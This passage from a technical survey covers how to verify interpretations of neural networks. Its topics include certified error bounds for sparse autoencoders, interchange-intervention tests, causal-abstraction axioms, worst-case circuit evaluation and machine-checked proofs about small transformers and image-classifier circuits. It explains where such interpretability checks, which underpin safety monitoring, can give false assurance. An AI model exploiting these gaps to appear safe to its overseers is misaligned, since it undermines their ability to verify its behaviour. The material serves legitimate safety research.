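After this training, the median certified gap was still large in absolute terms, at about 50. The box for the median sentence extended at most 0.69 from its centre in any coordinate, so guessing the centre would have been closer. The training also reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. In boxes that extended only 0.01, the original autoencoder had a certified gap of 11 and a retrained one had a gap of 30.

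Retraining helped the features themselves very little. The encoder's weighted sums have exact ranges over a box, so the verifier can work out which features are certain to stay in the top 20. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value anywhere in the box. Only two or three of the original 20 passed this test, and a safety argument can rely only on those. More may stay in practice, because the test assumes that all the competing features can reach their highest values at once, which may be impossible.

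Some of the changes may be faithful to the model. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the minor rewordings, and a good replacement should reflect real changes in the model's computation. But a different next token does not always mean that the model represented the text's meaning differently.

Li and colleagues provide evidence that the model often keeps the meaning when the autoencoder's features change. They trained probes on the raw activations to detect broad concepts, such as whether a request is harmful. They then replaced single tokens, choosing replacements that would disrupt the features as much as possible. The probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2.5. The probes tested only four concepts, so the model might still have lost finer distinctions.

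### From separate layers to the whole model

Each certificate holds for every vector in its box, including vectors that nobody recorded. But Ladner and Althoff drew the boxes around recorded vectors at each layer instead of computing the boxes from the inputs. A rewording or combination of synonyms that they did not try could produce a vector outside the box, so the certificates do not yet cover all rewordings of even one sentence.

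The direct remedy is to start with a set that contains every combination of synonyms and propagate it through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff found that the computed sets often become too wide to be useful because approximation errors build up from layer to layer.

They propose checking one block at a time instead. Each block gets an input box, and the first block's box contains all the synonyms. The verifier computes a set containing everything the block can produce from its box and checks that this set fits inside the next block's box, which is the step condition with a layer as the step. If every block passes, the boxes cover every state the inputs can cause, and each replacement's certificate applies to all of those states.

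The boxes are still too small for this check to succeed. At layer 6 of GPT-2, they would have to be about five times larger. Ladner and Althoff's measurements suggest that this shortfall is serious, although they describe the boxes as only "a bit too small". A retrained autoencoder's median certified gap rose from 95 with boxes that extended 0.1 in every coordinate to about 18,000 with boxes five times as wide. Enlarging one box also makes the check harder for the next block, because it must then cover a larger set of inputs.

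Ladner and Althoff suggest giving the verifier more time or retraining the model's blocks, so that each block produces a smaller set. A smaller set from one block would also help keep the sets from all later blocks small.

### Features that the dictionary lacks

A replacement can match the model closely and still have no feature for the concept that a safety claim depends on. In an extreme case, the replacement has two features for each coordinate, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), these 1,536 features reproduce every GPT-2-small vector exactly, so δ is 0 even though there may be no feature for "pathogen".

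A sparse dictionary can also leave a concept in the reconstruction error. If the concept never changes any coordinate by more than 0.5, a dictionary with a certified gap of 1 may omit it. A small gap does not prove that the dictionary has enough features, though Ladner and Althoff suggest that a gap that stays large despite training is a sign of too few.

Training a second sparse autoencoder is a simple way to look for features that the first one missed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, and two for Pythia 160M shared 42%. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder probably misses features that people could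 have understood.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found better agreement in a larger experiment with 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off near 8% even with 10 billion tokens. Older autoencoders without a TopK rule had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the vectors less accurately.

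Together, the unstable features covered much the same directions in every run, so they were not random noise, but each run split those directions into different features. A claim about activity anywhere in those directions would therefore be easier to reproduce than a claim about a single feature. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the model's predictions on average, though a rare feature could matter without much affecting the average.

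The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared smaller training runs for Gemma 2 2B with one that used 500 million tokens. A run with 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the full run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the features will eventually match under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. The shared directions that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggest that this condition fails for part of the dictionary.

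A proof that uses one dictionary remains valid even if other dictionaries differ from it, because the proof does not depend on where the cells came from. The differences matter when the claim depends on what a label means, as in "the model never explains how to grow a pathogen unless the pathogen feature is active". Such a claim needs evidence that the feature is active in every harmful state in scope, just as a claim based on a probe would.

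Researchers can avoid the reconstruction error by using the model's own units as features, such as the neurons in an existing model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. They could then trace how a model chooses the right closing quotation mark through just 12 units and 9 connections. Using the model's own units means there is no replacement network whose error must be bounded, and the list of units leaves out no part of the computation, though people still have to work out what the units mean. Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

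## Testing an abstraction with interventions

A label can fit a network's activations perfectly even if what it describes doesn't affect the network's later computation. For example, a probe might detect from a layer's activations that a text is in French, even though later layers don't use that information. Researchers therefore test a label by changing the internal state and observing the output. If the network uses what the label describes, replacing the state with one that has a different label should change the output as the abstraction predicts.

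### One swap, step by step

The basic test is an *interchange intervention*. An engineer runs the network on one input, the source, and saves part of its internal state. The engineer then runs the network on a second input, the base, with that part replaced by the saved values. Finally, the engineer makes the matching replacement in the abstract model and compares its output with the network's. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) build a general theory on such tests in *Causal Abstraction*. An algorithm with a few variables abstracts a network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

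Their example takes four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm for this has two intermediate variables:

- A is true if the first and second shapes match.
- B is true if the third and fourth shapes match.
- The answer is true if A and B are equal.

Geiger and colleagues set a small network's weights by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer represent A and the other four represent B.

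Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Here A is true and B is false, so the answer is false. Suppose the source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, for which B is true. Copying B from the source into the base makes both variables true, so the algorithm's answer changes to true. In the network, the engineer copies the values of the four B neurons from the source run into the base run, and the network's answer also changes to true. If later layers had not used those neurons, the answer would have stayed false.

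The 81 possible inputs give only 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations when A and B come from different sources. Geiger and colleagues checked them all, and the network always matched the algorithm.

Larger networks have too many possible swaps for this, so researchers usually sample them and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Because the measure is an average, readers can't tell from a score of 99.9% which swaps failed or how badly. Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative that takes the largest disagreement over all interventions, which is closer to what a safety claim needs. But sampling gives only a lower bound on that disagreement.

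### Four conditions on an interpretation

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, but Palumbo and colleagues also compare the intermediate labels. They divide the network into components that run in order, such as its blocks, and require the interpretation to have the same number of steps. Each point between components has its own alpha and gamma.

For an input x, let sᵢ(x) be the network's state after i components and aᵢ(x) the abstract state after i steps of the interpretation. Hᵢ is the interpretation's i-th step. restᵢ(v) is the answer the network gives if it continues from state v after component i. The four axioms must hold for every i, with x drawn at random from a stated distribution:

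- Prefix equivalence: P[alpha(sᵢ(x)) = aᵢ(x)] ≥ 1 − ε
- Component equivalence: P[alpha(sᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(alpha(sᵢ₋₁(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε
- Prefix replaceability: P[restᵢ(gamma(aᵢ(x))) = answer(x)] ≥ 1 − ε
- Component replaceability: P[restᵢ(gamma(Hᵢ(alpha(sᵢ₋₁(x))))) = answer(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

The equivalence axioms compare the interpretation's label at step i with the network's own label. The prefix version runs the interpretation from the input up to step i, while the component version restarts it from the network's own label just before step i. The replaceability axioms turn the interpretation's label back into a vector, put that vector into the network, and check whether the final answer stays the same.

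Component equivalence resembles the step condition from the soundness proof, but it applies only to states produced by random inputs and allows a fraction ε of those states to violate it. It also requires exactly one next label, whereas a sound abstract model may allow several.

Gamma here returns one vector from a cell instead of the whole cell, so a replaceability test tries only that vector. In the one-unit network, let gamma of "low" (h below 0.5) be 0.2. No three tokens can take h from 0.2 to above 0.62, but the tokens 2, 1, 1 take it from 0.48, which is also low, to 0.98. An engineer who tests 1,000 random strings in which token 2 is rare, as in the earlier example, will almost certainly find no disagreement. The estimate of ε is then about 0.003, even though the abstraction misses the path to the unsafe state.

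### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Their problems had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer answered 99.76% correctly.

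Under this interpretation, the first block reads the tokens and stores each clause as a unit. In the second block, 34 neurons test the formula against particular combinations of values for its five variables, which have 32 possible combinations. The rest of the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

For the first block, alpha compares the vector at each clause's second variable with each possible clause's typical vector and picks the closest. Gamma returns the typical vectors. For the 34 neurons, alpha labels a neuron "on" if its activation is above 0.5, and gamma sets every "on" neuron to 2.

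The measured values of ε were:

| Axiom | After the clauses | After the 34 neurons | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Component equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.00433 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Component replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.00433 |

Each number is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which Palumbo and colleagues computed with the Clopper-Pearson method. The smallest, 0.0000374, corresponds to no errors in 80,000 test formulas, for which the 3/n rule gives about the same bound. That value applies when "x1 or x2" and "x2 or x1" count as the same clause. If the order has to match, ε is 0.849.

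The interpretation gets at least one of the 34 neurons wrong for up to 18% of formulas, but its final answer differs from the network's for at most 1.3%. Several neurons can respond to the same formula, so getting one wrong often doesn't change the answer. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler description, in which each neuron responds if any of a few choices of values works. It described the neurons worse (an ε of 0.309 instead of 0.182) but predicted the final answer better (an ε of 0.0029 instead of 0.0128). Someone testing only outputs would therefore have chosen the description that fits the network's internal states less well.

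The test result also depends on gamma's value of 2. Real activations often stay below 2, but when Palumbo and colleagues used the lower threshold in gamma as well, ε for prefix replaceability rose from 0.0128 to 0.249. The label "on" covers both values, yet the test passes with one and fails with the other, which is a good reason to try several members of each cell.

### Why checking each component is not enough

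Suppose an interpretation has 12 components, and each passes component equivalence with ε = 0.02. The interpretation as a whole can go wrong on an input only if at least one component does. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

12 × 0.02 = 0.24

If each of 12 components in sequence agrees with the abstraction on 98% of inputs, agreement from input to output is guaranteed on only 76% of inputs. Agreement is this low if each component fails on a different 2% of inputs and no later component corrects the mistake. If the failures are independent, the guarantee improves only to 0.98¹², or about 78%. With 50 such components and no assumption of independence, the guarantee is 0%.

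The bound can also greatly understate agreement. For the 2-SAT transformer, adding the three component values guarantees about 81% agreement on the final answer, but direct measurement gives nearly 99%. Measuring the prefix axioms as well is a practical remedy that takes little extra work, since it only requires running the interpretation from the start.

Palumbo and colleagues deliberately damaged the interpretation to show that component equivalence can miss errors from earlier steps. They replaced each clause from the interpretation's first step with a random clause 1% of the time, which affects nearly 10% of formulas because each has ten clauses. Component equivalence for the second and third steps stayed at 0.182 and 0.00433, because those checks restart from the network's own labels. Prefix equivalence rose from 0.182 to 0.212 after the second step and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 after the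 third.

Passing every component check under the replaceability axioms does not guarantee even a weak bound without further assumptions. Palumbo and colleagues could derive one only by assuming that gamma exactly reverses alpha and that every component of the network is reversible, which is rarely true.

Parts that run in parallel can also hide errors in an abstraction. If two attention heads compute the same thing, replacing one with a wrong description may not change the output, because the other still supplies the right value. An engineer would have to replace both at once to notice the error. With many heads, there are too many combinations to test them all.

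### When the definition of a label decides the result

Palumbo and colleagues' second study used a one-block transformer from earlier work by Nanda and others. It receives two numbers, a and b, and returns the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The interpretation has three steps. The network first represents a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies. It then combines them into the sine and cosine of the sum, using identities such as

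cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

Finally, for each possible answer c, it adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five frequencies k and picks the c with the largest total. Every cosine in the total is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

The sines and cosines are continuous, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide when two values count as the same label. For the second step, rounding to one decimal place gave an ε of 1, meaning the labels practically never matched. They then counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything later in the network and in the interpretation. With this definition they found no errors, and ε fell to 0.000335.

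Both figures are correct. The first shows that the network's internal values do not exactly match those the interpretation describes, and the second shows that the differences do not affect the network's answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their broader definition makes the equivalence axioms a weaker check of what happens inside the network.

A different map from vectors to labels thus reduced ε from its worst possible value to nearly zero. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined how much changing the map can reduce such errors. Many interchange interventions first apply an *alignment map*, which rewrites the hidden vector in new coordinates. The engineer swaps some of these coordinates and then reverses the map. Researchers usually train the map so that the network's outputs after the swaps match those of a chosen algorithm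 as often as possible.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.
- No two inputs give the same vector at any layer.
- Every layer has vectors that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
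- The network solves the task.

The first three explain why this works. If every input has its own vector, the vector identifies the input. After a swap, the new coordinates come partly from one input and partly from another, and this mixture usually matches no real run. The map can therefore turn the mixture back into any vector, including one from which the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer, so in effect the map carries out the algorithm.

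The theorem does not prove that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. But in experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained maps that did well on swaps held back for testing. Their task was much like the one with the four shapes, but with vectors instead. In a small network with random, untrained weights, their most powerful map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%, although the network could not do the task.

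They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With powerful maps, the accuracy was near perfect for untrained models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training.

In practice, one algorithm, which copies the first input and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their most powerful map was too small for this algorithm.

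### Restricting the map in advance

The natural response is to choose a limited kind of map before looking at the results, commonly a linear map that only rotates the coordinates. Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model only once it was fully trained, so they distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not.

This restriction assumes that the network stores each variable along its own set of directions. Swapping whole neurons without a map is even stricter, because it assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts in neither way. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and note that a similar debate about probes was never settled.

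The assumption about the maps' complexity can change the conclusion. On the task with pairs of vectors, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggests that the comparisons were no longer stored there in a simple form. With powerful maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

Palumbo and colleagues discuss a case where a linear restriction helps. Suppose a network stores 1/x, but an interpretation says it stores x. Swapping outputs can't reveal the error, because copying 1/x from another input has the same effect as copying x. If alpha has to be linear, it must satisfy

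p/x + q = x

for fixed numbers p and q, and this has at most two solutions. The interpretation therefore fails as soon as the data contain three different values of x. The same restriction would also reject someone who only meant that the network keeps track of x in some form, which is true.

Anyone reporting such a test should fix the kind of map beforehand. They should also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, because even restricted maps sometimes score above chance there.

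An intervention test has to limit how complicated the map alpha can be, because a complicated map can compute the algorithm itself and raise the score even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm. A soundness proof doesn't need this limit, since a complicated alpha only makes the proof harder.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) likewise treat agreement with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, partly because several algorithms can fit one network. Their method tests whether two models share an interpretation, without stating what that interpretation is. They change parts of each model that play no role in the task to create variants, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is near 1 if the two models are hard to tell apart. On sentences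 like the one about Juana, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. A high score could justify studying a small model in place of a large one, but it is also an average over sampled sentences.

### Average inputs and worst inputs

Interpretability researchers often describe a network's behaviour on one task with a *circuit*, the few components and connections that supposedly produce that behaviour. To test a circuit, they keep its connections intact and replace the signals on all the others with signals from a run on a different input. If the circuit is right, the output should barely change.

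Most researchers reported the average change. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst cases for three well-known circuits. One completes sentences about who received an object, another picks a later year after "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", and the third names the next function parameter in a piece of Python documentation. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 task inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit over the million pairs:

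| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Next parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

These numbers are on a logarithmic scale. If the divergence uses natural logarithms and the model is almost certain of one token, a value of 5.15 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 1 in 170, and a value of 14.64 means about 1 in 2 million.

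The means are already large, partly because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired the inputs more freely than in the original data. For example, a replacement sentence could mention a different object and place as well as different names.

The worst inputs were ordinary sentences. The first circuit did worst when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace, possibly because other parts of the model become active in those contexts. The data included only eight objects, so others could be worse. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement input, which had a parameter called "file". The year circuit's worst cases were unsurprising. They combined a very late year with a very early one, and even then the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's.

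Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples it takes to bound a high percentile. The largest divergence among 59 independent samples is above the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, which is another form of the 3/n rule. By their calculation, bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 samples. No number of samples can bound the maximum. A million pairs built from 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacements are not a million independent samples, and they suggest counting them as 1,000, which is cautious.

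### How faithful the weight-sparse circuits are

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues have much smaller circuits, which people can trace by hand. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues froze every unit outside it at that unit's average activation, and kept removing units from the circuit as long as the task loss stayed at 0.15 or below. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right completion a probability of about 86%. Removing only the circuit's units from the full model made it perform much worse, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient for the task at that level.

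They state that their circuits are nevertheless "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", a stricter test from 2022. Causal scrubbing has two requirements:

- If the explanation treats two values of a unit as equivalent, exchanging them must not affect performance.
- If the explanation treats a unit as irrelevant, the engineer must be able to give it any value that it takes on ordinary training text.

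The circuits met the first requirement for some tasks but not for others. Freezing units at their averages is a weaker version of the second requirement because it tests only one value for each unit, much as a replaceability test uses only one vector for each cell. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the full second requirement much harder to satisfy. They argue that using averages loses little, since an unnatural average value should usually make a circuit look worse. That is reasonable for typical performance, but a rare value of an "irrelevant" unit could still change the output.

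An imperfect circuit can still be useful for finding failures. One of these circuits determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and uses two brackets if the average is high. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long nested list would dilute the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both kinds of input caused errors in the model, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability. A failure reproduced in the full model is real regardless of how faithful the circuit is, just as replaying an abstract path on the real system can confirm an alarm.

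### The claim that these tests support

If a test on fresh random inputs succeeds, we can say with 95% confidence that the network and abstraction tested disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs and swaps drawn from the stated distribution. This bound applies to the alpha, gamma and alignment map fixed in advance.

The confidence level applies to each ε separately. The 2-SAT table has 12 values, each with a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that none is too low could be as low as 40%. To be 95% confident in all of them, an engineer needs about 99.6% confidence in each. When a test produces no errors, this raises the upper limit on ε from 3/n to about 5.5/n.

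If the abstract model never gives an unsafe answer, and its final answer differs from the network's on at most a fraction ε of inputs, then the network gives an unsafe answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The best ε for the 2-SAT transformer, 0.0029, still allows up to 2,900 unsafe answers per million inputs. As with state models, running the network and counting unsafe answers gives the same kind of limit. The interventions add evidence about how the network reaches its answers, which can help people decide where to look for failures and where to draw the cells for a proof.

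Testing every input in the scope removes the need for a confidence level and a distribution. The modular-addition transformer has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the test included about 8,900 of them. Running the rest would take little time. If prefix equivalence held on all 12,769, the interpretation would give the right label at every step for every input, for that network in that number format. For a scope too large to enumerate, the same conclusion requires a proof.

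## Machine-checked claims about small transformers and circuits

An interpretation of a network can shorten a proof about a large set of inputs, because inputs that the network handles in the same way can share one check. Researchers have tried this, using a computer to do the checking, on transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, on circuits in image classifiers, and on a circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2-small. These checks covered different kinds of objects, and the last was done on a model that its author had partly rebuilt.

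### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the models get 99.92% right on average.

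The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 has a weight of 3.4 and the 39s have a combined weight of 3, so the 40 gets about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, accuracy stayed practically the same.

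Many interpretability tests would stop there, but a proof has to allow for the parts of the model that the interpretation leaves out. Gross and colleagues use *pessimal* ablation, which sets those parts to whatever values make the model perform worst. Suppose position can shift each attention score by up to 0.31, roughly the average size of its effect. In the worst case, it lowers the score of the 40 and raises the scores of the 39s. The 40 then has only 1.9 times the weight of each 39, its share of the attention drops to 38%, and the proof can't count this input as correct.

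The model may well answer that input correctly anyway. Worst-case ablation gives a lower bound on accuracy, and a poor interpretation lowers the bound without making it false.

### A few inputs that stand for the rest

Worst-case values alone would still leave 16.8 million inputs to check, so Gross and colleagues also group the inputs. For example, instead of checking 12, 7, 40, 25, the proof checks simpler inputs that have the same largest and last numbers and only one other number, such as 12, 12, 40, 25 and 7, 7, 40, 25. It keeps the last number the same because the head uses that number to compute the attention scores. If the model is right on the simpler inputs, it is right on the original.

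To see why, compare the right answer, 40, with some wrong answer. The model prefers the right one exactly when

Σ wᵢ·(gᵢ + d) > 0

where wᵢ is the attention weight of the i-th number before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, gᵢ is how strongly copying that number favours the right answer, and d is how strongly the direct path from the last number to the output favours it. Each number adds one term to the sum. Leaving order aside, the sum for 12, 7, 40, 25 is the average of the sums for the two simpler inputs, so it is positive if both of those are. The proof deals with order by assuming the worst one.

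There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the largest, last and other number. The simpler inputs are an abstraction of the inputs, not of the internal states. This abstraction is sound because an input counts as correct only if every simpler input that represents it passes.

| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) |
| Check the three-number inputs | 0.953 | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
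| Avoid listing all sets of three numbers | 0.70 | 2²¹ (2 million) |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It leaves about 787,000 inputs undecided for an average model. An engineer could find exactly which answers are wrong by running the model on only those inputs, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to run it on all of them. This matters for a safety claim because a proof that 95.3% of answers are right doesn't rule out any particular wrong answer.

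The third proof needs less computation because it bounds different parts of the network separately, but this loosens the bound when the parts vary together. Suppose one part contributes 10 − 10y and another contributes 10y + z, where y lies between 0 and 1 and z between −1 and 1. The total is 10 + z, which is at least 9. Minimising each part separately gives 0 and −1, for a total of −1. If the proof first moves the 10y to the first part, it recovers the bound of 9. Gross and colleagues use this adjustment in the proof that reaches 0.70, and without it the bound falls to 0.35.

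They tried 102 proof strategies: running the model on every input, the three-number proof, and 100 variants of the kind that needs less computation. With these variants, models that fitted the interpretation more closely got better bounds for the same amount of computation.

### Why small errors lead to empty bounds

The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices. One pattern in the product, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times stronger than the next. Replacing the product with that pattern causes only a small error.

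Multiplying the matrices takes time, so one way to shorten the proof is to simplify each of the four matrices first and then bound the combined error. When Gross and colleagues did this, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy they could prove was too low to be useful.

Errors mostly cancel in practice, but a worst-case bound must cover the case where they all add up. Each multiplication here adds up 32 products. If every product has an error of 0.1 with a random sign, the total error is typically about 0.6, but the bound must allow for 3.2, or 5.7 times as much. Over the three multiplications needed to combine four matrices, this ratio grows to 5.7³, or about 180. In a deeper network, this comes on top of the growth from layer to layer calculated earlier.

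Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless, because they have no known pattern that a proof could use. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones. This would probably give more informative numbers, but it would no longer give a guarantee that covers every input.

### Other tasks, and proofs that nobody writes by hand

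Two follow-ups applied the method to networks with ReLU units. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier papers had explained these networks in two incompatible ways, and neither explanation led to a useful bound on accuracy.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both papers had missed. Their verifier builds an idealised network from the explanation, computes how far it scores the right answer above the others, and bounds how much the real network can differ from it. The verifier counts an input as correct if the difference is too small to change the answer. This proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, three times faster than running every input. With only 14,400 inputs, the time saved hardly matters. The proof is more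 useful as a test of the explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs promising for this because they take into account many of the qualities of a good explanation.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines the MLP in transformers that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. The MLP adds up the outputs of hundreds of neurons. The paper shows that this sum approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. The exact area has a simple formula, and the error depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is. This gives a useful bound on the MLP's output for all inputs, in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the model on each input.

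People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how, in principle, to derive such a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from a single list of features. On a small story-writing model, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

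Much of the error within an MLP comes from several features acting on the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction loss by about 20%. The larger share should make later proofs tighter, although the bound for the whole model is still too loose to guarantee anything.

### Circuits certified against the full network

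The circuits in the previous section were measured on sampled inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits that provably agree with the full network over a continuous region. They start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time. They leave a part out only if the verifier α,β-CROWN proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the full network. The verifier runs the circuit and the full network on a shared input, much as in the difference network for sparse autoencoders.

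For the first guarantee, they set everything outside the circuit to zero. The output for the correct class must then stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's, for every image in a small region around each of three given images. They compared this with the usual method, which checks only the three images themselves:

| Network | Parts | Largest change to each input value | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Parts kept (sampled / proved) | Average time to find a proved circuit |
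|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 19% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 47% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| German traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet runway images | 8 filters | 0.005 | 10% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second to find. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. All the proved circuits hold over their regions and are only slightly larger than the sampled ones.

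A circuit must be larger to hold over a larger region of inputs. When each MNIST pixel could change by 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the proved ones kept about 29 of the 34 neurons. For TaxiNet, when the allowed change was doubled to 0.01, almost nothing could be removed from the network. A small circuit may therefore describe only how the network behaves very close to a few images.

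The tolerance on MNIST was 2.0, so a circuit could pass and still choose a different digit when the top two scores were close. Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter requirement, that the winning digit keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the sampled circuits met it.

### Patching over a range, and what "minimal" means

The second guarantee concerns *patching*, which means replacing the activations outside the circuit, usually with zeros or averages. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit to work with every set of values that those activations take on inputs in a region. Of the circuits found with zeros or averages, between 33% and 63% passed, depending on the network. These percentages exclude the 31% of these circuits on CIFAR-10 for which the verifier timed out. Finding a circuit that provably passes took from 3 minutes for TaxiNet to 90 minutes for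 CIFAR-10.

This test is easy to pass when the region is small, because the replacement values are then almost the same as the original ones. In the extreme case, nothing changes and even an empty circuit passes. Hadad and colleagues once got an empty circuit in a related experiment and excluded it from the results. Readers of such a certificate should therefore check the region and the tolerance before the size of the circuit.

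They distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal:

- *Quasi-minimal*: it contains at least one part whose removal breaks the agreement.
- *Locally minimal*: removing any single part breaks it.
- *Subset-minimal*: removing any group of parts breaks it.
- *Cardinally minimal*: no circuit with fewer parts agrees with the network.

A network that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1, has three parts, one for each term. Removing any single part changes the output, so the network is locally minimal. But removing both ReLU parts does not change the output, so it is not subset-minimal.

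Removing parts one at a time gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never breaks the agreement. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds for circuits that must pass both tests at once, under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any values one group of neurons can take must be able to occur with any values another group can take. Real networks will often violate the second condition. For example, two neurons that both compute ReLU(x) always have the same value. The certificate of agreement is then still valid, but the circuit may be larger than necessary.

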